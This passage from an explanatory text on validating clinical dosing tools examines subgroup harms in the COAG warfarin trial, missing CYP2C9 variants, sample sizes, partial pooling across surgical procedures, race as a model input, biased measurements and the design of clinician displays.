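Doses that are too high and too low can cancel out in a group's average signed error, so a team also needs to know the share of dangerous errors in each direction. Percentages are usually more informative than milligrams. For example, an error of 7 mg of warfarin a week is a third of the dose for someone who needs 21 mg but a seventh for someone who needs 49 mg.

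Dose errors matter because of their effects on patients, so the next measure is time in range, with time above and below the range reported separately. The last measure is clinical benefit, such as fewer bleeds or clots. It matters most but is the hardest to measure by group because serious events are rare. For example, the main trial described below recorded 14 major bleeds among 1,015 patients in four weeks.

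### A warfarin trial in which the average hid a harm

*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports the COAG trial, which tested whether genetic information improves the first doses of warfarin. Researchers randomly assigned 1,015 patients at 18 US centres to one of two dosing algorithms. Both used clinical information such as age, body size, other drugs and whether the patient was Black, and one also used three gene variants. The algorithms set the dose for five days, and neither patients nor clinicians knew the actual dose for four weeks. The main outcome was time in range from day 4 or 5 to day 28.

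| Patients | Number analysed | Time in range with gene data | Time in range without | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Black | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| Others | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |

Overall, the gene data appeared to make no difference. But Black patients lost 8.3 points, or about two days in range over the period, while other patients may have gained slightly. About 27% of the patients were Black, so the two results almost cancel:

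$$\frac{255\times(-8.3)+700\times2.8}{955}\approx-0.2$$

The average effect depends on which patients enrol. If only 5% of the patients had been Black, the same two effects would have averaged to a gain of 2.2 points, and the trial would have had too few Black patients to detect the harm.

Gene data also widened the gap between Black patients and other patients. Black patients spent 2.6 percentage points less time in range with the clinical algorithm and 13.6 points less with the genetic one.

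There are good reasons to take this subgroup result seriously, even though such results are often flukes. Kimmel and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and balanced the two arms by race. They also tested whether the effect differed between the groups and got a p-value of 0.003, which is much stronger evidence than a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other. They acknowledge that the difference could still be due to chance. The trial was too small to tell whether the difference led to more bleeding.

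### How missing gene variants cause overdoses

An enzyme made by the gene CYP2C9 clears most of warfarin's active form from the body. People with a slow version of the enzyme need less of the drug. The COAG algorithm included two slow variants, 2 and 3, which are fairly common in Europeans. It left out variants 5, 6, 8 and 11, which also reduce the enzyme's activity and occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry. It also left out rs12777823, a variant near CYP2C9 that is associated with a lower warfarin dose in African Americans.

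A patient with variant 8 would therefore have had a normal result on the COAG test, so the gene-based algorithm would have recommended a dose for someone who clears warfarin at a normal rate. The clinical algorithm didn't use gene results, so it couldn't make that mistake.

Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms that exclude genotypes*, measured the resulting errors in 274 African Americans whose warfarin dose was known. The algorithm on the WarfarinDosing website overestimated the dose by a median of 1.2 mg a day in patients with one copy of rs12777823, 2.0 mg in those with two copies, and 2.2 mg in those with a CYP2C9 variant. A version that adjusted for the missing variants predicted doses better.

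The review *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that the rs12777823 variant has a frequency of 0.25 in African populations. If people inherit their two copies of this DNA site independently, about 44% ($1-0.75^2$) have the variant in at least one copy.

Lindley, Limdi and colleagues (2022), in *Warfarin Dosing in Patients With CYP2C9\*5 Variant Alleles*, looked for a much rarer variant, CYP2C9\*5, in 2,298 patients. They found it in 2.3% of Black patients and 0.07% of White patients. Algorithms that ignored it overestimated carriers' doses by 30%, or 1.87 mg a day on average. Testing for the variant halved the dosing error in carriers. But averaged over all Black patients, an error of 1.87 mg a day in 2.3% of them is only 0.04 mg a day, too small to notice in a subgroup average.

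This mechanism fits the COAG results, in which Black patients in the genetic arm were more likely to have an INR above the target range, a sign of too much warfarin. The trial's rules may also have prolonged the overdoses. After day five, staff in both arms adjusted the algorithm's dose by percentages. If a patient's dose was still 30% too high, a 10% cut would leave it 17% too high. The explanation is still an inference, since Drozda and colleagues studied different patients and measured dose errors rather than time in range.

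### What later trials and algorithms changed

Two other large trials found that genetic dosing helped, but neither provides much evidence about Black patients. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that patients in the EU-PACT trial spent 67.4% of the time in range with genetic dosing and 60.3% without it. The trial's 455 patients were 98% White, and the comparison group got a fixed starting dose, which is easier to outperform than a clinical algorithm.

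In the GIFT trial of 1,650 older people having hip or knee replacements, 10.8% of patients given genotype-guided warfarin doses had a major bleed, a very high INR or a clot, or died, compared with 14.7% of those given clinically guided doses. Gage, Bass and colleagues (2017) report in *Effect of genotype-guided warfarin dosing on clinical events and anticoagulation control* that 91% of the patients were White, which leaves about 150 people from all other backgrounds. The trial used the three gene variants from COAG and one more, but none of those specific to African ancestry.

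Warfarin-dosing algorithms have improved unevenly. Lindley and colleagues added CYP2C9 variant 5 to the WarfarinDosing website. But *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that, among the 100 published algorithms whose data were at least 5% from Black patients, only 36% included any CYP2C9 variant other than 2 and 3. Algorithms built only on Black patients explained a median of 34% of the variation in dose, compared with 51% for those built only on White patients. *Warfarin*, a 2018 review, notes that researchers had developed algorithms for African-American patients but had not tested them in clinical trials.

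Newer machine-learning models can have the same gap in their data. The warfarin consortium's records, used in *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, lack variants 5, 6, 8 and 11 and rs12777823. The study also tested the range its model gave around each predicted dose. A 90% range should contain the true dose for 90% of patients, and overall it did so for 89.8%. The records use four labels for Black patients, and the range contained the true dose for 82% of those labelled "Black", 69% of "Black or African American", 62.5% of "African-American" and 60% of "African American". Across all four labels, it contained the true dose for 114 of 154 patients (74%), so the true dose fell outside the range for about a quarter of Black patients rather than the expected tenth.

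The model's dose ranges had been nearly the same width for everyone, about 38 mg a week, which is more than many patients' entire weekly dose. A second method varied the width, making it about 47 mg for the "Black" group and 27 mg for Japanese patients. This raised coverage for "Black or African American" patients from 69% to 86.5%. Wider ranges give clinicians a better idea of how unsure the model is, but they don't improve the recommended dose.

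### Choosing groups and setting limits

A team should choose which patient groups to compare before looking at the results, starting with biological factors. For most drugs, these are age, sex, weight, kidney and liver function, other medicines, and any gene variants known to affect the dose.

Broad ancestry labels can hide large genetic differences that affect dosing. The VKORC1 variant that increases sensitivity to warfarin has a frequency of 0.89 in East Asians and 0.15 in South Asians, so about 79% of East Asians and 2% of South Asians have two copies. Good results for a group of "Asian" patients who are mostly Chinese or Japanese are therefore weak evidence that the tool doses Indian patients well. The label "Black" has a similar problem, since most of the warfarin evidence for this group comes from African Americans and Brazilians, who differ genetically from many populations in Africa.

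Access to care also affects who is in the records. Coots and colleagues describe a heart-failure score trained on hospital data in which Black patients died less often than others. This may be because the Black patients who were admitted had better access to cardiologists than most. If so, the score could underestimate the risk at a hospital that serves poorer patients.

Warfarin data may similarly leave out patients whose dose never settles, because researchers often recruit only people on a stable dose. Someone who keeps missing blood tests because the clinic is too far away, for example, may never reach one. Developers should therefore also compare results by language, insurance, distance from the hospital and how often patients have tests.

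Some errors appear only in combinations, for example when an opioid dose is safe for old people and for people with kidney disease but not for old people with kidney disease. A team can't test every combination, because three age bands, two sexes, three levels of kidney function and four ancestry groups make 72 groups, and COAG's 955 patients would average 13 in each. Testing a few combinations with a plausible mechanism makes more sense. A team can also combine rare features that have the same effect, such as all the CYP2C9 variants that slow warfarin clearance.

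The team also needs to decide how much harm it would accept in any group. Suppose a hospital would tolerate a loss of up to 5 percentage points of time in range. The tool then passes in a group only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above −5. By that rule, COAG's genetic algorithm passes for non-Black patients (lower limit −1.0) but fails for Black patients (−15.0). It also passes for all patients together (−3.4), so a hospital that checked only the overall result would have approved it.

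The rate of dangerous recommendations needs its own limit. If a tool makes no dangerous recommendations for $n$ patients, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 30 patients that is 10%, so finding no dangerous recommendations in a small group is only weak evidence that the tool is safe for that group.

### How many patients each group needs

To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two equal arms with 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many patients per arm:

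$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. COAG's planners wanted to detect a difference of 5.5 points in time in range and assumed a standard deviation of 25:

$$n=\frac{2\times25^2\times2.8^2}{5.5^2}\approx324$$

That makes 648 patients in total, and a team that wants the same chance of detecting the same difference within one subgroup needs 648 patients from that subgroup. COAG analysed 255 Black patients. With about 128 in each arm, it had only a 42% chance of detecting a difference of 5.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.8 points. A trial with the same proportion of Black patients as COAG would need about 2,400 people to include 648 Black patients.

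Showing that a tool affects two groups differently requires even more patients. If the groups are the same size, detecting a 5.5-point difference between the tool's effects on them takes 648 patients per arm in each group, or 2,592 in total.

A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that a tool works equally well for everyone. Suppose a subgroup has 30 patients in each arm, and time in range is 6 percentage points lower with the tool. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +7 points. The result is not significant, but it is compatible with a much greater loss than Black patients had in COAG. The same caution applies to the OVISS results by race. To claim that a group does no worse, the team needs an interval narrow enough to exclude the loss it has decided is unacceptable. If the tool makes no difference, excluding a loss of 5.5 points also takes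 about 324 patients per arm.

Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a tool with no real differences between groups, the chance of at least one significant result is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The usual corrections reduce false alarms but also make real harms easier to miss. Because a missed harm can injure patients and a false alarm only leads to some extra investigation, a team can follow up every worrying result and save the corrected tests for its published claims.

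Signed dose error can reveal problems in groups far too small for a trial. To enroll 648 carriers of variant 5, a trial measuring time in range would have to screen about 28,000 Black patients. Lindley and colleagues had only about 18 Black carriers, but the average overestimate of 1.87 mg was larger than the standard deviation of 1.64 mg, so the error was obvious.

### Should the tool use race as an input?

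Kidney function shows why people disagree about using race in dosing tools. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so these tools often rely on an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The standard estimate uses age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Older equations also included race. At the same creatinine level, they gave Black patients a higher estimate, which suggests healthier kidneys.

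Critics argued that the race term in kidney function estimates made Black patients seem healthier than they were and could delay specialist care or a transplant. Many hospitals responded by reporting the non-Black figure for everyone. Coots and colleagues object that this figure typically underestimates Black patients' kidney function, because the race term was included to make the estimates accurate for both Black and non-Black patients.

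A dosing tool can harm patients by wrongly dropping a race term or wrongly including one. In the earlier vancomycin example, suppose the race term adds 16% to the estimate of clearance. If a patient's true clearance is 4 litres an hour and dropping the term lowers the estimate to 3.45, the recommended dose falls from 2,000 mg a day to about 1,725, and exposure is 431 instead of the intended 500. If the true clearance is 3.45 and including the term raises the estimate to 4, the patient receives 2,000 mg a day and exposure is 580. Both exposures are within the target of 400 to 600, but the first patient has a higher risk of an undertreated infection and the second has a higher risk of kidney damage.

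A low estimate of kidney function may speed up a patient's transplant referral but reduce the dose of a drug the patient needs. Policymakers may reasonably want to give Black patients more access to transplants, but Coots and colleagues argue that they should confront that choice directly. Changing the kidney estimate to increase access would also change drug doses.

The main argument for including race is accuracy. If a tool omits race and has nothing better to explain a real difference between groups, its doses will be wrong on average for at least one group. The main argument against is that race is a crude stand-in for genes, diet, income and access to care, and using it can encourage doctors to treat it as a biological fact about the patient. Using race can also make doses inaccurate for individuals. For example, a warfarin tool that has no gene data and lowers the dose for "Asian" patients,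 based on data mostly from East Asians, will underdose many Indian patients.

The best solution is usually to measure what race was standing in for. Researchers replaced race in the kidney equation with cystatin C, a protein the kidneys also filter, and the new estimates are about equally accurate across groups. This is harder for warfarin. Both COAG algorithms included race, and the genetic one still did worse in Black patients. Adding the variant rs12777823 may not remove the need for race, because *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that it is common in other groups but lowers the dose only in people of African ancestry, although *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* describes it as effectively absent in White and Asian patients. The variant is probably inherited with another one that nobody has identified, so an algorithm may need the patient's ancestry to interpret it.

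If no better variable is available, a team can build the tool with and without race and compare the benefit in each group. Coots and colleagues did this for diabetes screening, using data from about 18,000 people. The version without race was clearly less accurate, but 94% of people got the same recommendation from both, and including race increased the estimated benefit by only 0.2%. Most of the people whose recommendation changed were close to the screening threshold and had little to gain or lose. The result could differ for dosing, because a race adjustment changes the dose for everyone in the group. Anti-discrimination law also limits the choice.

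Testing a tool across racial groups requires recording patients' race, even if the tool doesn't use race as an input. When developers removed race from a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, they reported similar overall accuracy but didn't report accuracy by racial group, so readers can't tell whether the change helped or harmed any group.

### When the measurement itself is biased

A dosing tool that doesn't use race as an input can still treat racial groups differently if it relies on a measurement that is less accurate for some of them. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Suppose a tool recommends a lower opioid dose when the oximeter reads below 92%. If a patient's true level is 89% but the oximeter reads 93%, the tool will recommend the full dose, even though opioids slow breathing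 and the patient is already short of oxygen.

The usual evaluation could easily miss this. If developers also use the oximeter to count breathing problems, the error that causes the harm also hides it, and the tool appears equally safe in every group. They need an independent measurement, which for oximeters is a blood sample taken from an artery within a few minutes of the reading. They can then calculate the average difference between the two measurements in each group, and the share of patients whose oxygen was dangerously low despite an acceptable oximeter reading. Clinicians usually take arterial samples from sicker patients, so the results may not apply to everyone.

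Other instruments are less accurate in patients with certain illnesses. Some glucose meters read too high in patients with anaemia, which is common after heart surgery, and a tool that relies on those readings will recommend too much insulin. Comparing meter readings with laboratory results at each level of anaemia would reveal the problem.

The outcome a tool learns from can also be biased. Coots and colleagues describe software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so at the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. Similarly, if nurses record less pain for patients who don't speak their language, an opioid tool trained on recorded pain scores could learn that those patients need less relief.

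### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the errors differ. If the tool lacks a variable that affects the dose, adding that variable is the most direct solution. This approach worked for warfarin, at least for predicting doses. But the information has to arrive in time, and in the COAG trial only 45% of patients in the genetic arm had their gene results before the first dose.

More data from the affected group helps if the tool has the right variables but too few examples, but does little if the variables are missing. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* (Steiner, Giles and colleagues, 2021) used records from 1,734 US Latinos and Latin Americans, a group that made up less than 1% of the consortium's data. Refitting the consortium's equation to these patients did not make it more accurate, with 47.0% of predictions within 20% of the true dose, compared with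 47.9% for the original. Across the genetic models, an average of 49.1% of predictions for White patients and 40.0% for Black patients were within that range. None of the models had full data on the African-ancestry variants.

Recalibration, which shifts a group's doses by its average error, is easy to do and works if the tool is wrong by a similar amount for everyone in the group. It would probably fail for Black patients on warfarin. Drozda and colleagues found that doses from the consortium's equation were 0.8 mg a day too low for patients without the rs12777823 variant and 0.7 mg a day too high for those with a CYP2C9 variant. Shifting every dose by the same amount would make one of those errors worse.

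The last option is to restrict the tool to groups in which it works. Prescribing guidelines do this for genetic warfarin dosing by advising clinicians to dose without genetic information if a patient of African ancestry hasn't been tested for the relevant variants. COAG's results support that advice for African Americans. But when Steiner and colleagues tested dosing equations on Black Latino patients, the one without genetic information predicted 33.3% of doses to within 20% of the true value, and the one with it predicted 41.1%. They suggest that these patients may have less African ancestry than those in COAG. The subgroup was also small, and accurate predictions don't guarantee better time in range, as COAG showed. Still, a hospital that restricts a tool needs to test whatever the excluded patients will get instead, because it could be worse.

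## Checking doses across surgical procedures

A tool that doses every age and ancestry group well can still get doses wrong after particular operations. Some operations hurt much more than others. Heavy blood loss can reduce blood flow to the liver and kidneys, which clear most drugs, and replacement fluids dilute the remaining drug. During a long anaesthetic, sedatives and opioids build up in fat and muscle, then seep back into the blood afterwards. A patient with a nerve block needs less opioid, and a patient who has started eating usually needs more insulin than one who is still fasting.

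The type of operation also influences the dose clinicians choose, so it can confound the relationship between dose and outcome in the records. If a hospital routinely gives more opioid after chest surgery, which itself causes breathing problems, a model without data on the type of operation will overestimate how much the opioid contributes to those problems.

Local prescribing habits account for some of patients' apparent need for a drug. In *Predicting opioid consumption after surgical discharge*, Varghese, Peters and colleagues (2025) followed 4,267 surgical patients in 25 countries and asked whether they had taken opioids in the week after going home. In high-income countries 42% had, compared with 9% in low- and middle-income countries. Only three patients took an opioid without a prescription. A model trained on these records therefore learns who gets a prescription as well as who needs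 pain relief.

### Grouping thousands of procedure codes

Hospitals record operations with thousands of codes, and most codes have too few cases for a model to learn from. Developers usually group them.

The simplest method uses a few broad classes. In the fentanyl and propofol study, Lim and colleagues used five, and the class called "other" held 40% of the cases. Varghese and colleagues sorted operations by severity instead, as minor, intermediate or major. Their own data show what this hides:

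| Operation | Severity class | Patients | Took opioids after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement | Major | 256 | 51% |
| Bowel resection | Major | 393 | 24% |
| Appendix removal | Intermediate | 761 | 25% |
| Groin hernia repair | Minor | 576 | 18% |

Bowel resection is in the same class as knee replacement, but patients used opioids about as often after it as after appendix removal. In an analysis that accounted for country and other factors, the odds of taking opioids were nearly 14 times as high after knee replacement as after appendix removal, so differences between countries don't explain the gap. The model can recover some of the detail lost in this grouping because its inputs also include how much opioid each patient took in the 24 hours before discharge. A tool that recommends a dose at the end of an operation doesn't have this information.

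A clinical hierarchy groups codes by body part and type of procedure, so it puts related operations together even though they can need different doses. *Application of machine learning to identify risk factors for outpatient opioid prescriptions* covers 3,202 patients who had one of three spinal operations. At the first outpatient visit, 71% of patients with a neck fusion got another opioid prescription, compared with 56% after a fusion lower in the spine and 53% after a lumbar laminectomy, which removes bone to relieve pressure on nerves. However, the patients with the lower fusion needed comparatively more opioid. A single category for spinal surgery would hide both differences.

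A third method describes each type of operation using data from past patients who had it. Lou, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk*, tested a model that predicts who will need blood during surgery. One of the model's inputs was the transfusion rate among past patients who had the same type of operation at the same hospital. The same model could then adapt to 45 hospitals without retraining.

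Past transfusion rates were much less useful alone than when the model combined them with facts about the patient. Catching 96% of the patients who needed blood would have required blood-typing tests for 52% of patients at the median hospital using past rates alone, compared with 33% using the model.

This method needs more care in a dosing tool than in a transfusion model. A past transfusion rate is close to what a transfusion model has to predict, but a past average dose only describes what clinicians gave, which may have been too much. Historical data also go out of date when surgeons change their technique but the procedure code stays the same.

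### Partial pooling for operations with few cases

A team should check the average signed dose error for each operation separately, whichever grouping it used to build the tool. Many of these averages will come from only a few patients. Suppose the tool's doses are 2% too high on average across all operations, but 20% too high for one operation with 12 cases. Twelve cases are too few to treat the 20% as a reliable estimate, but ignoring it could leave a real problem in place.

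Partial pooling combines the two averages, giving the operation's own average more weight as its cases accumulate:

$$\hat\theta=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,(\bar y-\mu)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average error for the operation, $n$ its number of cases and $\mu$ the overall average. The standard deviation of errors between patients having the same operation is $\sigma$, and the standard deviation of true average errors between operations is $\tau$. With $\sigma=40\%$ and $\tau=8\%$,

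$$\hat\theta=2+\frac{64}{64+1600/12}\times(20-2)\approx2+0.32\times18\approx8$$

The tool's doses for this operation are an estimated 8% too high, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% too low to 21% too high. With 25 cases, the estimate would give equal weight to the operation's own average and the overall average.

The estimate depends on which operations the team pools. Suppose the 12 cases are shoulder repairs, and the tool's doses for shoulder operations are 15% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5% between operations. Pooling the repairs with other shoulder operations gives an estimate of about +16%, twice the earlier estimate. Pooling within a clinical family is usually more sensible if the family has enough cases to give a reliable average. As with patient groups, the team should choose the families before it sees the errors.

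A type of operation with an average dose error of only +2% still needs a separate check for large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40%, about a third of patients get a dose more than 20% too high.

### When the tool should decline

The simplest rule is to withhold recommendations for any operation whose interval extends beyond the hospital's limit for average error. With a limit of 15% in either direction, the operation with 12 cases fails because its interval reaches +21%. If 100 cases had an average error of +8%, the interval would narrow to about 0% to +14%, and the tool could start recommending doses for that operation.

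The same rule covers new operations. When an operation has no cases, the estimate is the overall average of +2%, with an interval from about −14% to +18%, so the tool declines to recommend a dose. Even that interval assumes that the new operation resembles the existing ones. A team can test this assumption by removing one operation at a time from the training data and checking the tool's doses on it. Varghese and colleagues ran this kind of check on their severity classes.

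A minimum number of cases is easier to explain to staff. Lou and colleagues required 50 past cases of an operation before relying on its history, and this excluded only 2.1% of cases. Fifty cases is still a small number for detecting a rare harm.

Doses are harder to check for combined operations. If the tool uses only the code for the main procedure, it may underestimate the patient's needs. Adding the usual doses for both procedures could cause an overdose, because the patient has one anaesthetic and one recovery. A common combination, such as a heart bypass with a valve replacement, can have its own category, and partial pooling can supplement its data with data from each procedure alone. The tool should not recommend a dose for an unusual combination. Varghese and colleagues excluded patients who had several organs removed together or had to return to the operating theatre, so their results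 do not cover either group.

Developers can design the tool from the start to withhold some recommendations. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a sedation model that can abstain and leave the decision to the clinician. The hospital should still track which patients get no recommendation.

### Whether GLUCOSE would work after other operations

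GLUCOSE, the insulin tool for the first day after heart surgery, was trained on data from 5,228 patients at one Boston hospital. Desman and colleagues tested it on 920 other patients from that hospital and on 649 from a database covering 208 US hospitals. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points for the Boston patients and 0.39 points for the external patients.

A comparison with specialists shows a similar decline. Two endocrinologists reviewed the full records of ten patients from each dataset and wrote down the hourly doses they thought best. GLUCOSE's average error against those doses was 0.90 units for the internal patients and 1.90 for the external ones. The doses patients actually received were off by 1.97 and 2.24 units, so GLUCOSE's advantage shrank from 1.07 units to 0.34.

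The external group was also highly selected. Desman and colleagues excluded 4,838 patients whose records of insulin or blood-pressure drugs were unclear, more than seven for each patient they kept. They ran GLUCOSE on nearly all of these patients and found that it recommended similar doses, but without reliable records nobody can tell whether those doses would have been right.

Testing a tool in many hospitals shows how well it transfers between hospitals, but not how well it transfers between types of operation. About 71% of the patients in the Boston data had a bypass, and most of the rest had valve surgery. The data have gaps even within heart surgery. The Boston data list 221 operations on the tricuspid valve and none on the pulmonary valve, although another 1,424 entries don't specify the valve. The external data include one tricuspid operation and no pulmonary ones.

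Desman and colleagues broke down their results by sex, race and diabetes, but not by operation. In every subgroup, patients' glucose was in range for the most time when their clinicians' doses matched GLUCOSE's. This is weak evidence, because doses match most easily when a patient has steady glucose and needs little insulin.

These results could justify a trial in adults during the first day after a bypass or common valve operation, but they don't support using GLUCOSE after a hip replacement or liver transplant. The tool has no information about food, which matters little on the first day after heart surgery, when patients eat almost nothing. Hip replacement patients may be eating within hours, and transplant patients often get steroids that raise glucose. Desman and colleagues expect other settings to need adapted versions, and Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise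 Blood Sugar Management*, the developers' announcement, lists this as future work.

### Warfarin after heart surgery

Patients are unusually sensitive to warfarin just after heart surgery, so a tool trained on other patients could recommend too high a dose. Dryden's *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* describes a tool that a Toronto hospital built for this group. The hospital had too few heart-surgery patients to train on, so the team added people taking warfarin for other reasons, such as a clot in the lung. Of the 780 training cases, 72% had none of the heart operations listed in the paper. All 195 test patients were under the heart-surgery service.

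The effect depended on the type of model. One that averaged five methods put 48.2% of its predictions within 20% of the true dose in cross-validation, but only 32.8% on the heart-surgery patients. Its average error hardly changed, rising from 1.13 to 1.16 mg a day. The percentage within 20% fell partly because the heart-surgery patients needed less warfarin, so the same error in milligrams was a larger share of the dose. They were also about twice as likely to take amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that strengthens warfarin's effect.

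A random forest, which averages many decision trees, performed better, with 39.5% of its predictions within 20%. The team chose it because it had the lowest error on the test patients, so 39.5% is probably slightly too high.

Patients with a mechanical mitral valve have a higher target INR (2.5 to 3.5) than the other patients in the study (2.0 to 3.0), so Dryden's team built a second model for them, using 165 cases. But 109 of those cases were also in the data for the first model, because the patients had the general code for valve replacement and went home with an INR between 2.5 and 3.0, which fits both targets. Each patient has only one target, so each of the 109 cases was wrongly included in the data for one of the models. A code that recorded which valve the surgeon replaced, and with what, would have prevented this.

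INR targets also differ between countries. Dryden describes a Chinese reinforcement-learning study of 10,408 valve patients that aimed for an INR of 1.8 to 2.5. Even a very accurate tool from that study would give many Canadian patients too little warfarin after the same operation.

The Toronto hospital began using its tool in September 2021. Of the first 18 patients, 11 (61%) went home with an INR in range, compared with 47.5% of earlier patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 36% to 83%, and the difference from earlier care may be due to chance (p = 0.37).

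### Opioids, pain and groups defined by patient and operation

Many opioid models cover only one kind of operation, which avoids mixing different kinds. *A Review of Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict Persistent Postoperative Opioid Use* lists separate models for spinal surgery, knee replacement, hip replacement and keyhole joint surgery. Separate models can be more specific, but a hospital would need to validate and maintain each one, and rare operations would still have no model.

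Varghese and colleagues built one model for 19 operations. It predicts whether a patient will take any opioid after discharge, so that doctors can avoid unnecessary prescriptions, but it doesn't recommend a dose. When they tested it on 826 patients at two Australian hospitals, its ability to rank patients by risk fell from 0.84 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among patients with a predicted risk below 50%, 28% took an opioid, up from 17% in the original test.

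The Australian group included thyroid surgery, which was new to the model, but no orthopaedic surgery. The external test therefore left out the operations with the greatest need for opioids. Some of those operations were also rare in the original data. The odds of taking opioids were 23 times as high after shoulder replacement as after appendix removal, but this estimate came from 19 patients and had a 95% interval of 4 to 122.

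In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) studied 14,263 orthopaedic patients in Florida. Their model predicted whether average pain on the day after surgery would exceed 4 out of 10. It predicted high pain for every young adult, although 19% of them had low pain, and it missed about half of the older adults with high pain. A tool that used these predictions to recommend opioid doses could overtreat young adults and undertreat older ones.

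Some of this difference may come from the operations, since young and old people often have different orthopaedic surgery. Davoudi and colleagues checked seven patient characteristics, alone and in pairs, but didn't break the results down by operation. The type of procedure contributed far less to the predictions than age did. The operations may still differ in how much pain they cause, because the hospital used nerve blocks heavily, and these may have reduced pain most after the most painful ones.

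Dividing patient groups by type of operation makes them even smaller. Women who didn't speak English made up 0.86% of the Florida patients, or about 123 people, an average of about six for each of 20 types of operation.

Partial pooling can help here too. The team estimates the effect of the operation and the effect of the patient group, adds them, and adjusts the total only as far as the data on the combination justify. Suppose a tool's doses are 2% too high overall, 8% too high for one operation and 7% too high for patients with kidney disease. The operation adds 6 points and kidney disease adds 5, so the expected error for patients with both is +13%. Now suppose eight such patients had doses 40% too high on average. If the standard deviation is 40% between patients and 5% between combinations, the estimate rises to

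$$13+\frac{25}{25+1600/8}\times(40-13)=16$$

With a 15% limit on the estimated average error, the tool passes for patients having the operation and for patients with kidney disease, but fails for patients in both groups. The hospital can withhold the tool's recommendations for patients in both groups while it collects more cases, and keep using the tool for everyone else having the operation.

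## What clinicians need to see, and how they respond to it

A tool can pass every check on its doses and still cause harm if clinicians follow its mistakes or ignore its good advice. The tool's display affects whether they do either, and a hospital can test the display before the tool influences any patient's treatment.

### Information about the tool and about the dose

Some information is the same for every patient: who was in the training data, which groups the developers tested, how the tool has failed, and which version is running. For GLUCOSE, it would include that all the training patients had heart surgery at one hospital and that the developers didn't compare results by operation. The version number lets staff check whether a recall like EndoTool's affects the software they use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, argues that users need to know a system's intended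 use, limits, uncertainty and evidence to decide whether to trust, verify or reject its advice. The law requires some of this information.

Other information applies only to the current recommendation: the inputs, any missing data, the uncertainty, the usual dose for similar patients and the reason for the change.

A tool's general limitations should appear on the screen when they apply to the patient, because a nurse adjusting insulin at 3 a.m. won't look them up in the documentation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used off-policy evaluation to score a sepsis tool on 6,928 patients. The tool scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians overall, but 2.98 points lower than them among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That shortfall against the clinicians could be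 due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. A doctor who knew only the overall score would trust the tool too much with the most complicated patients. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging these cases on the screen.

### A display for one insulin dose

The display for a single recommendation might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Item | What the nurse sees |
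|---|---|
| Patient | Name and wristband number; 9 hours after bypass surgery |
| Recommendation | 2 units an hour (pump now at 5) |
| Glucose readings used | 128 mg/dL at 14:02, 6 minutes ago; 165 at 13:00; 190 at 12:00 |
| Reason for the change | Glucose has fallen 37 mg/dL since 13:00 on 5 units an hour |
| Predicted glucose at 15:00 | On 2 units: 125 (likely range 95 to 155). On 5 units: 100 (70 to 130) |
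| Usual dose | Half of similar patients got 3 to 5 units; 8% got 2 or less |
| Missing or old data | No potassium result for 7 hours |
| Not considered | Food; steroids given during surgery |
| Choices | Give 2 units; give another dose; stop insulin and call the doctor |

The patient's name, the time and the earlier readings help the nurse catch a result that is old or belongs to another patient. Comparison with the usual dose shows that this recommendation is unusual, although clinicians may have been giving too much in the past. The dose box starts empty, so accepting the recommendation takes as much effort as changing it. A vasopressor display would show blood pressure instead of glucose, along with the body weight used in the calculation.

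Clinicians often want extra detail to be available on request. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician wanted a short explanation by default and a "what-if" analysis one click away. But a clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the prediction clashed with their own view. A clinician who does this and agrees with a wrong dose would never see a warning hidden behind a click, so warnings belong on the first screen.

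Sepsis clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) doubted that extra information would change decisions that guidelines already determine. They thought it would be more useful later in treatment, when practice varies, for example by highlighting something unusual about the patient.

### What feature attribution explains

Many tools explain a recommendation by listing the inputs that affected it most. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), divides the dose among the inputs. It calculates how much the dose changes when the model receives input $i$, averaged over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

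$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

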